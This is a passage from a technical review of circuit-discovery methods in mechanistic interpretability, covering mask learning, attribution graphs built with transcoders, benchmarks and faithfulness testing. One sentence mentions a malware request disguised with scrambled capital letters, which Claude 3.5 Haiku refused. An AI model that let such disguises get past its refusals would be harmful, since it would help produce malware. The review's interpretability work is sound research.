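The third approach gives each part of the network an adjustable mask value z between 0 and 1 and trains the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. The signal that a component sends on becomes

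z·o + (1 − z)·o′

At z = 1 it is the clean signal, and at z = 0 it is the counterfactual one. Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, originally learned masks in order to find out whether a part of a network contained linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by removing the linguistic classifier and training the masks to reduce

D(G‖C_z) + λ Σ P(z_i ≠ 0)

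The first term penalises a circuit whose predictions differ from the full model's. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the number of components the circuit is expected to keep. A plain count changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so training adjusts the probability that each mask is nonzero. With λ = 0.01, dropping a component improves the total only if doing so raises D by less than 0.01. After training, every mask is rounded to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 250 to obtain circuits of different sizes.

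Their version put masks on components and then counted every edge between the ones that remained. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put them on the edges. The input of component b becomes

x_b = e + Σ [ z_ab·o_a + (1 − z_ab)·o′_a ]

so the circuit can keep a's connection to b and drop its connection to c. All the masks change together during training, which means that this approach can in principle recognise two edges that matter only in combination. The price is a separate training run for each behaviour and each level of sparsity.

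Given enough freedom, optimisation may assemble a subgraph that produces the behaviour even though the trained network did not work that way. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by scrambling the weights of a small model and searching for an induction circuit that could no longer exist. With zero ablation, subnetwork probing still found subgraphs that improved the score, and to some extent it also did so with counterfactual signals. ACDC was less prone to finding such subgraphs.

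### Splitting signals without gradients

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that splits a component's output into a relevant part, usually its deviation from the average, and an irrelevant remainder. It follows both parts through the later layers and measures how much of the relevant part reaches each target. CD-T uses no gradients and requires no training.

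Linear steps are easy to split into relevant and irrelevant parts, but attention multiplies queries by keys, which mixes the parts. Suppose a query of 3 has a relevant part of 2 and an irrelevant part of 1, and a key of 4 has a relevant part of 3 and an irrelevant part of 1. The product is 12, of which CD-T counts 2 × 3 = 6 as relevant. It assigns the other 6, which includes the products of relevant and irrelevant parts, to the remainder. The relevant share and the remainder always add up exactly to the real signal. But assigning the mixed products to the remainder is a convention, so the relevant share is not the same as the effect of an intervention.

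Hsu and colleagues report that their method recovered the attention heads in three published circuits with an average AUC of 97%, and that it ran in seconds where ACDC often took hours. The nodes in their experiments were attention heads, or heads at particular positions in the text.

### Checking against known circuits

Matching a circuit found by hand is informative only to the extent that the circuit is correct. For the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues reconstructed a 37-edge reference circuit from the description by Heimersheim and Janiak, who lacked the software to test individual connections. The full model favours the right argument name by an average of 0.48 logits. With only the reference circuit intact, the average was −1.6, which means it favoured the wrong name. ACDC found a very similar circuit of 34 edges that scored −1.7. A larger circuit, with 258 edges, scored 0.58, much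 closer to the full model, but a comparison with the reference would count most of its edges as errors.

To avoid this problem, researchers use networks whose circuits they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues used two such models, one that reverses a list and one that calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Their circuits have 15 and 10 edges, respectively. The table gives the AUC for edges, with signals replaced either by counterfactual ones or by zero. The searches minimised KL divergence on the language tasks and the distance from the correct output on the Tracr tasks.

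| Reference circuit | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zero | Subnetwork probing, counterfactual | Subnetwork probing, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Tracr, fraction of x | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Tracr, reversed list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

With zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovers both circuits compiled with Tracr but does little better than chance on IOI. With counterfactual signals, it does worse on the compiled circuits and better on IOI. Zero ablation probably suits the compiled models because a zero in them often means that a variable is absent, whereas in GPT-2 it has no such meaning. Tuning ACDC on Tracr alone would therefore favor zero ablation, which works worse on all three language tasks.

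The choice of metric has a similarly large effect. On Greater-Than, ACDC's AUC falls from 0.853 to 0.461 when it uses the task's own metric instead of KL divergence. The headline result of 68 edges came from using the task's own metric at one threshold, so it was a good result from a setting that did poorly over the full range of thresholds.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of networks trained with gradient descent, which makes their weights closer to those of ordinary trained networks. The training also enforces a known circuit in each network. The researchers swap internal signals between inputs and reward the network for responding as a chosen program would. They also penalise any influence from components outside the intended circuit.

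MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, combines one network that has a built-in circuit with ordinary language models. For the network with the built-in circuit, it reports the AUC for recovering the known edges. For the language models, whose correct circuits nobody knows, it measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. One total increases with faithfulness, and another measures how far faithfulness is from 1, matching the two purposes that Mueller and colleagues distinguish. According to Makou and colleagues, the version of EAP-IG that blends the inputs performs best on average on MIB, though other attribution methods remain competitive. In a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, other teams improved on the benchmark's results by combining several methods and by regularising the selection of edges.

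Success on a built-in circuit shows that a method can find a circuit when one exists, but it is weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary pretrained models. InterpBench's training suppresses contributions from outside the intended circuit, and a compiled program doesn't need backup components. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, negative name movers and components that serve several tasks. A method that gets a perfect score on Tracr may therefore miss part of a redundant mechanism in GPT-2, or return a neat subgraph for a behaviour that is spread across much of the network.

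### Larger models and newer methods

Gradient-based methods take little enough compute to use on models much larger than GPT-2 small. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It studied how a model predicts whether a living thing comes next, as in "The victim was examined by the", or a lifeless one, as in "The victim was blinded by the". Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, while the other models needed between 7% and 13%.

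Random circuits of the same size scored at least 85 percentage points lower, so the choice of edges clearly matters. However, Punzo and colleagues kept only the examples that the model got right, which left 45–50% of the sentence pairs, and then only those with a clear margin. The faithfulness scores apply to these easier cases.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) puts thirteen search methods into one software library, CircuitKIT. It compares six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small, using the same examples and the same limit on circuit size. Two of the six have not yet appeared in this report. EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight path with one that adapts to the model to avoid flat regions. IBCircuit learns masks with a penalty on the information that passes through them, and it needs no counterfactual prompts.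 The overlap column gives how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among a method's 15 highest-scoring components.

| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual signals | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Published heads found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 of 15 | 3,322 |
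| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 of 15 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 | 25 |

The times include evaluation. EAP-GP found one more published head than EAP-IG, but it took about 1.6 times as long and did much worse under zero ablation. EAP-IG shows no advantage over plain EAP here, but the comparison covers only one task and one random seed, and its circuits consist of whole components instead of edges.

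The result for CD-T seems to contradict Hsu and colleagues' 97%, probably because CircuitKIT ranks MLP blocks together with attention heads, and MLP blocks filled twelve of CD-T's top fifteen places. Wang and colleagues' circuit lists only heads, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task without its MLP blocks, so an overlap of zero does not prove that CD-T's selection was poor. ACDC's low scores also call for some caution, because ACDC selects a variable number of edges, and Seth and colleagues had to convert these into a fixed number of components. They think this conversion caused the poor result.

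CircuitKIT also includes relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP's gradients with coefficients from another technique for tracing contributions through a network. Seth and colleagues classify RelP as a research method and have validated it only on IOI in GPT-2. They publish no scores for it, so their comparison gives no evidence that it improves on EAP.

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small on twelve behaviours, then tested it on seven others. The policy takes as input each edge's attribution score and the current faithfulness. It can cut up to 30 selected edges at once, cut all edges leaving one component, or stop. Its reward increases as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka defines faithfulness as 1 − D/D_cut,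 where D_cut is the divergence with every edge ablated.

The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9 on five of the behaviours. Khadka ran EAP-IG with two metrics, logit difference and KL divergence, and the table gives the smaller of the two circuits. Khadka applied the policy directly to the first three behaviours and trained it further for the last two.

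| Behaviour | ACDC | Runs of the model for ACDC | EAP-IG | Policy | Runs of the model for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |
| Capital of a country | not reached; best 0.72 | 5,171 | 3,000 | 650 | 2,364 |

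ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared, so testing edges individually is still worthwhile, though slow, when size matters most. EAP-IG takes far less compute and does nearly as well on Greater-Than, but it needs thousands of edges where the behaviour depends on many weak contributions. The policy's run counts exclude the roughly 600,000 runs of the model used to train it and the further 40,000 or so used to train it on each new behaviour. Khadka acknowledges that the policy neither takes the least compute nor finds the smallest circuits.

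The experiment does show some transfer from one behaviour to another. On six of the seven new behaviours, the pretrained policy found smaller circuits after 80 rounds than policies trained from scratch found after 200, whose circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. On the seventh, the policy trained from scratch found a circuit that was no smaller and was less faithful. The policy also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. This shortlist was too small for induction. In GPT-2 small, Khadka had to keep about 16,000 edges, half of the graph, to make a faithful circuit possible, and left induction out of the experiment.

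## Circuits made of learned features

The searches described so far choose among parts of the architecture, mostly attention heads and MLP blocks. Even a perfect ranking of these parts may produce a circuit that is hard to interpret, because one head or block often does several unrelated jobs. Dividing the blocks into neurons doesn't solve the problem, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars.

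One probable cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron takes part in all three. But if only one concept is present at a time, later layers can still identify it, because the dot product of the layer's activity with that concept's direction is positive, and with the other two directions it is negative. Here the directions have clear meanings even though the neurons don't. Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they train an auxiliary model to find them.

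### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the network, expresses it in terms of a much larger set of features, and rebuilds it:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec a + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to reduce

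‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. In the two-neuron layer, the second concept at strength 0.8 gives the vector (−0.4, 0.69). Describing this vector neuron by neuron takes two numbers whose sizes add to 1.09. A feature that points in the concept's direction needs only one number, 0.8, so its activity penalty is smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the technique to language models.

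In *Sparse feature circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features as the nodes of a circuit. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, as EAP and EAP-IG do for heads and blocks. They added whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as an extra node, so that the rewritten model still gave the same output. Readable nodes also let people edit a circuit by hand. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They made it rely less on gender by ablating the features that a person judged to be about gender.

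An autoencoder describes the vectors before and after an MLP block but not the computation between them. A transcoder has the same form and the same two-part objective, but it reads the block's input and predicts the block's output. Each feature has one direction it reads and another it writes. The direct influence of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

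### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt, so building one doesn't require a dataset of similar sentences or a counterfactual prompt. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

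They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

where a_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for a model of 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

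The replacement model is the original model with the reconstructions substituted for its MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output.

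They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. At each layer and position, they add an error node, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used for rescaling at the values the original model computed. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes make up any difference by construction.

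With these parts frozen, every direct interaction between features is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The weights of the edges into t add up to its input. Suppose feature t receives 3.0 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its input is 2.9, and if that exceeds t's threshold, t is active. EAP's scores only estimate the effect of an edge, whereas this sum is exact, though only for the local replacement model.

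### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, the three inputs become 0.77, 0.13 and 0.10. If t in turn provides half of the input to the output token, the path from the first feature through t has a strength of 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.38. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, which they calculate for every pair of nodes at once with

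B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A is now the matrix of scaled weights. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Several of the remaining features often do the same job. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features respond to different forms of the word "digital", but only the word's first letter matters here. The researchers group such features by hand into a supernode, which they draw as one box. They tried automatic clustering, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. The diagrams in their papers therefore depend on human judgement as well as on the pruning rule. To limit the risk of fitting their interpretation to the results, Lindsey,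 Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose the labels and groupings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* before they measured the effects of interventions.

One of their graphs describes how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and another runs more directly from "Dallas" to the answer. To test the intermediate step in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

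### Adding 36 and 59

In Haiku's graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path approximates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for sums near 92. Another path determines the sum's last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A fuller version of the diagram also has a path of intermediate precision.

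Between the features for the inputs and those for the sum, the graph contains what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. A short argument explains why some such step is needed. A feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), counting its threshold as part of f. It follows that

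h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left are positive. Then at least one term on the right is also positive, so the feature wrongly responds to 1+3 or 2+4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that responds to particular combinations. The argument applies to a model's own neurons as well as to transcoder features, but it does not show that Haiku's intermediate step is the one in the graph.

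The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each supernode's activation in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole final-digit path and left the features for approximate size mostly intact. The model answered 98, with the tens digit unchanged. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the 8, but by the same logic reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and the model answered 91. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any exact account of how the model computes the final digit.

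The same lookup feature is also active in texts with no plus sign. In one academic citation, it helps to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is evidence from a different setting that the feature represents the final digit of a sum.

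When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to this procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

Arithmetic features are unusually easy to label, because researchers can plot a feature's activity over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented 6 plus 9, because they were judging it from ordinary text. Researchers have no such plot for checking the labels of features about refusals or medical symptoms.

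### How well the graph matches the original model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The interventions are also less demanding as tests than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and clamp the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, so the direct effects predicted by the graph are almost bound to appear. The interventions mainly test predictions about later steps. For example, if the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A tests whether C falls too. They usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features to negative multiples of their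 normal values to change the output.

They also ran more systematic tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs predict nearby effects fairly well but are much less reliable for long chains.

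Later work has mostly used scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a circuit contains everything the model uses. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several designs on the same 100 prompts. Its best transcoder scores 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, against 0.577 and 0.894 for one trained separately on each layer. The two papers used different setups, so we can learn little about which transcoder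 is better by comparing their scores.

Neither a low share of error nor agreement on outputs establishes that the features interact as the original components do. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's predictions on 98.7% of tokens in the paper's own tasks. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition does not explain why one kind of circuit was absent at that size. But a replacement model could produce the same tokens through different interactions, which could be why the circuit is missing from the graph.

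*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model that computes Boolean functions and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same results. The training objective probably encourages this because it penalizes activations. A chain of two features needs two activations, while an early feature that writes directly to both later outputs needs only one.

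Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a path of seven successive steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, which may be part of how the original model works.

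Other omissions are easier to see. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features. If the model answers a question because its "can't answer" features were switched off, those features won't appear unless the researcher already suspects them and adds them.

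### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs built with frozen attention patterns do not explain why a head attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output because a head attended there, but it does not show why the head did so. Simple accounts of induction heads had already explained this for small models. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified the right option.

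Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. The score that a head gives a position, before the scores at all positions compete, is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i · W_QK v_j)

plus terms for constants and errors. Here i runs over features at the position that attends, j runs over features at the position it might attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Each term says how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

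For "Aunt Sally", the important heads appeared to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features, and changing where those features were active changed the model's answer.

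To separate the contributions of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. This makes connections through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so the edges may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied. The formula also does not directly explain the final attention pattern, which depends on how each position's score compares with the others.

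*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further until most of its attention connections have no effect. In one comparison, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, down from more than forty in the original model. The simpler graph describes the retrained model rather than the original. Many newer graphs still leave attention out. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds such graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, by replacing all 32 targeted MLPs and keeping the attention layers as they are. The replacement model reproduces the overall composition of an image but often gets textures and small objects wrong.

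### Do the features belong to the network?

A feature with a clear meaning could still be a product of the text or the autoencoder rather than of what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia language models with wholly or partly random weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector each time it occurred, which destroyed any stable link between words and the network's activity.

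A large language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then tried to use it to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. At 6.9 billion parameters, features from trained and random networks scored about the same, while the control scored near chance. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar for the trained and random networks. The fact that a feature is readable and scores high is therefore only weak evidence that the network learned it during training.

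The two sets of features still differed. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network largely preserves the sparse structure of its input text, in which case the autoencoder may correctly describe a trivial computation. Two earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random networks, one in a single-layer transformer and the other in models that play chess. The first agrees with Heap and colleagues' own data, where the gap was larger in smaller models. For chess, Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts such as a knight fork may not be sparse like concepts in language. Evidence for a feature circuit has to come from testing how interventions change a trained model's behaviour, since features can have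 readable labels even in a network with no behaviour to explain.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in the trained network. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers, and more in some models. Other features varied more from one training run to the next. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of those were copies, so some features that aren't copies also recur.

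Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons, with weak activations set to zero, did worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced the neurons' poor result, then trained one linear correction to the output of the pruned neurons. The corrected neurons reconstructed the MLP output less accurately than transcoders but matched the model's predictions better, which weakens the case for abandoning neurons. Transcoders still capture fine distinctions that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

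### Dividing the weights, or training fewer of them

Instead of looking for features in a network's activity, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) divide up its weights. Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row. For every input, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance g of each piece on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

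g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact. A piece with g = 0 may be present, absent or anything in between, so the output must not depend on it. A further penalty keeps the importances low, so that few pieces count as necessary for each input. Because the pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, this approach avoids a replacement model with weights of its own. The main evidence so far comes from toy models with known mechanisms, which are far smaller than Haiku.

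Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the problem in a different way, by training weight-sparse transformers. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so each component can read from and write to only a few others. Their 12-node circuit for closing a quotation is small enough to describe in full. One early neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the matching mark. The researchers still had to search for this circuit, but among the model's own neurons and weights, without error nodes or frozen attention.

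At a given model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model with comparable capability.

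## Whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

The usual evidence for a circuit, whether it consists of attention heads or learned features, is a faithfulness score. To conclude from a high score that a search found the right circuit, we have to assume that the score is stable under reasonable changes to the test, that the average score is representative of individual prompts, and that a higher score means a better circuit. Researchers have tested all three assumptions since 2024, and none holds without qualification.

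### How the score changes with the test

Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit came from one particular test, mean ablation of heads, in which they kept each of the circuit's heads intact only at the word positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that such a test involves:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original signals
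- whether to treat word positions separately
- whether to remove clean signals or restore them
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then scored the IOI circuit again with other settings. The score fell when they used signals from individual sentences with three unrelated names instead of averages over such sentences, but the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes, not edges. Ignoring word positions also lowered the score. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially, and when they kept only the connections in the published diagram, at the published positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this setting best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

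Variengien's earlier test found that the drawn connections reproduced about 50% of the model's preference for "Mary", whereas Miller and colleagues' test put the figure above 100%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Variengien reported an average and Miller and colleagues a median, but they still differ widely for the same diagram.

Some of the variation comes from how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit. The score was also higher for sentences that name the giver first, and it rose steadily with the number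 of sentences used to compute the averages for mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. For the docstring circuit, edge ablation gave much better results with averages than with signals from single prompts. A circuit in Pythia 2.8B, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, scored 0% accuracy under resampling. The counterfactual prompt always named a player of a different sport, so the replacement signals pushed the model towards a wrong answer. With averages, even ablating the whole model leaves an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. The researchers who traced this circuit only wanted to find where the recall happens, so the 0% does not refute their findings.

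### Testing components or connections

A list of the heads in a circuit is a weaker claim than a diagram of how they interact, and the two need different tests. A node-level test keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, while an edge-level test keeps only the connections in the diagram.

The difference between node-level and edge-level tests can be large. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can feed 409 later inputs: the query, key and value of each of 132 later heads, 12 MLP blocks, and the output. If the diagram contains only one of these connections, a node-level test still leaves the other 408 intact. Makou and colleagues, who call this source-level evaluation, found that it raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can also carry signals that work against the right answer, which may be why the IOI circuit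 scores higher in edge-level tests.

A similar leak occurs when researchers test a circuit by denoising, because the clean signals they insert can leave the circuit through connections that the diagram omits. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for circuits specified as a set of edges, and position-specific ablation for circuits specified by position. Both choices follow from the claim being tested, but the choice of replacement signal does not, and often no option is correct.

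### The ablation as part of the task

The Tracr network that calculates the fraction of x's shows why no single replacement signal is correct. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt of a given length, so resampling leaves the signal unchanged and the edge looks unnecessary. The same edge looks essential under zero ablation, which removes the positions. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

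ACDC did badly on the two Tracr networks with counterfactual signals because Conmy and colleagues had used reference circuits that contained the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues replaced these with the edges needed under resampling and adapted all the search methods to work on edges. ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient-based method then recovered both circuits perfectly. Any comparison with a published circuit can be distorted in the same way if the search uses a different ablation from the one used to define the circuit.

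To score well on the apple sentence under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, it needs only the parts that choose between the names. A difference between the two scores is therefore not necessarily an error, and neither is the only measure of the circuit's faithfulness.

Newer circuits have the same problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored eight circuits under three ablations. One of these, optimal ablation, replaces excluded signals with constants trained to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness.

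| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
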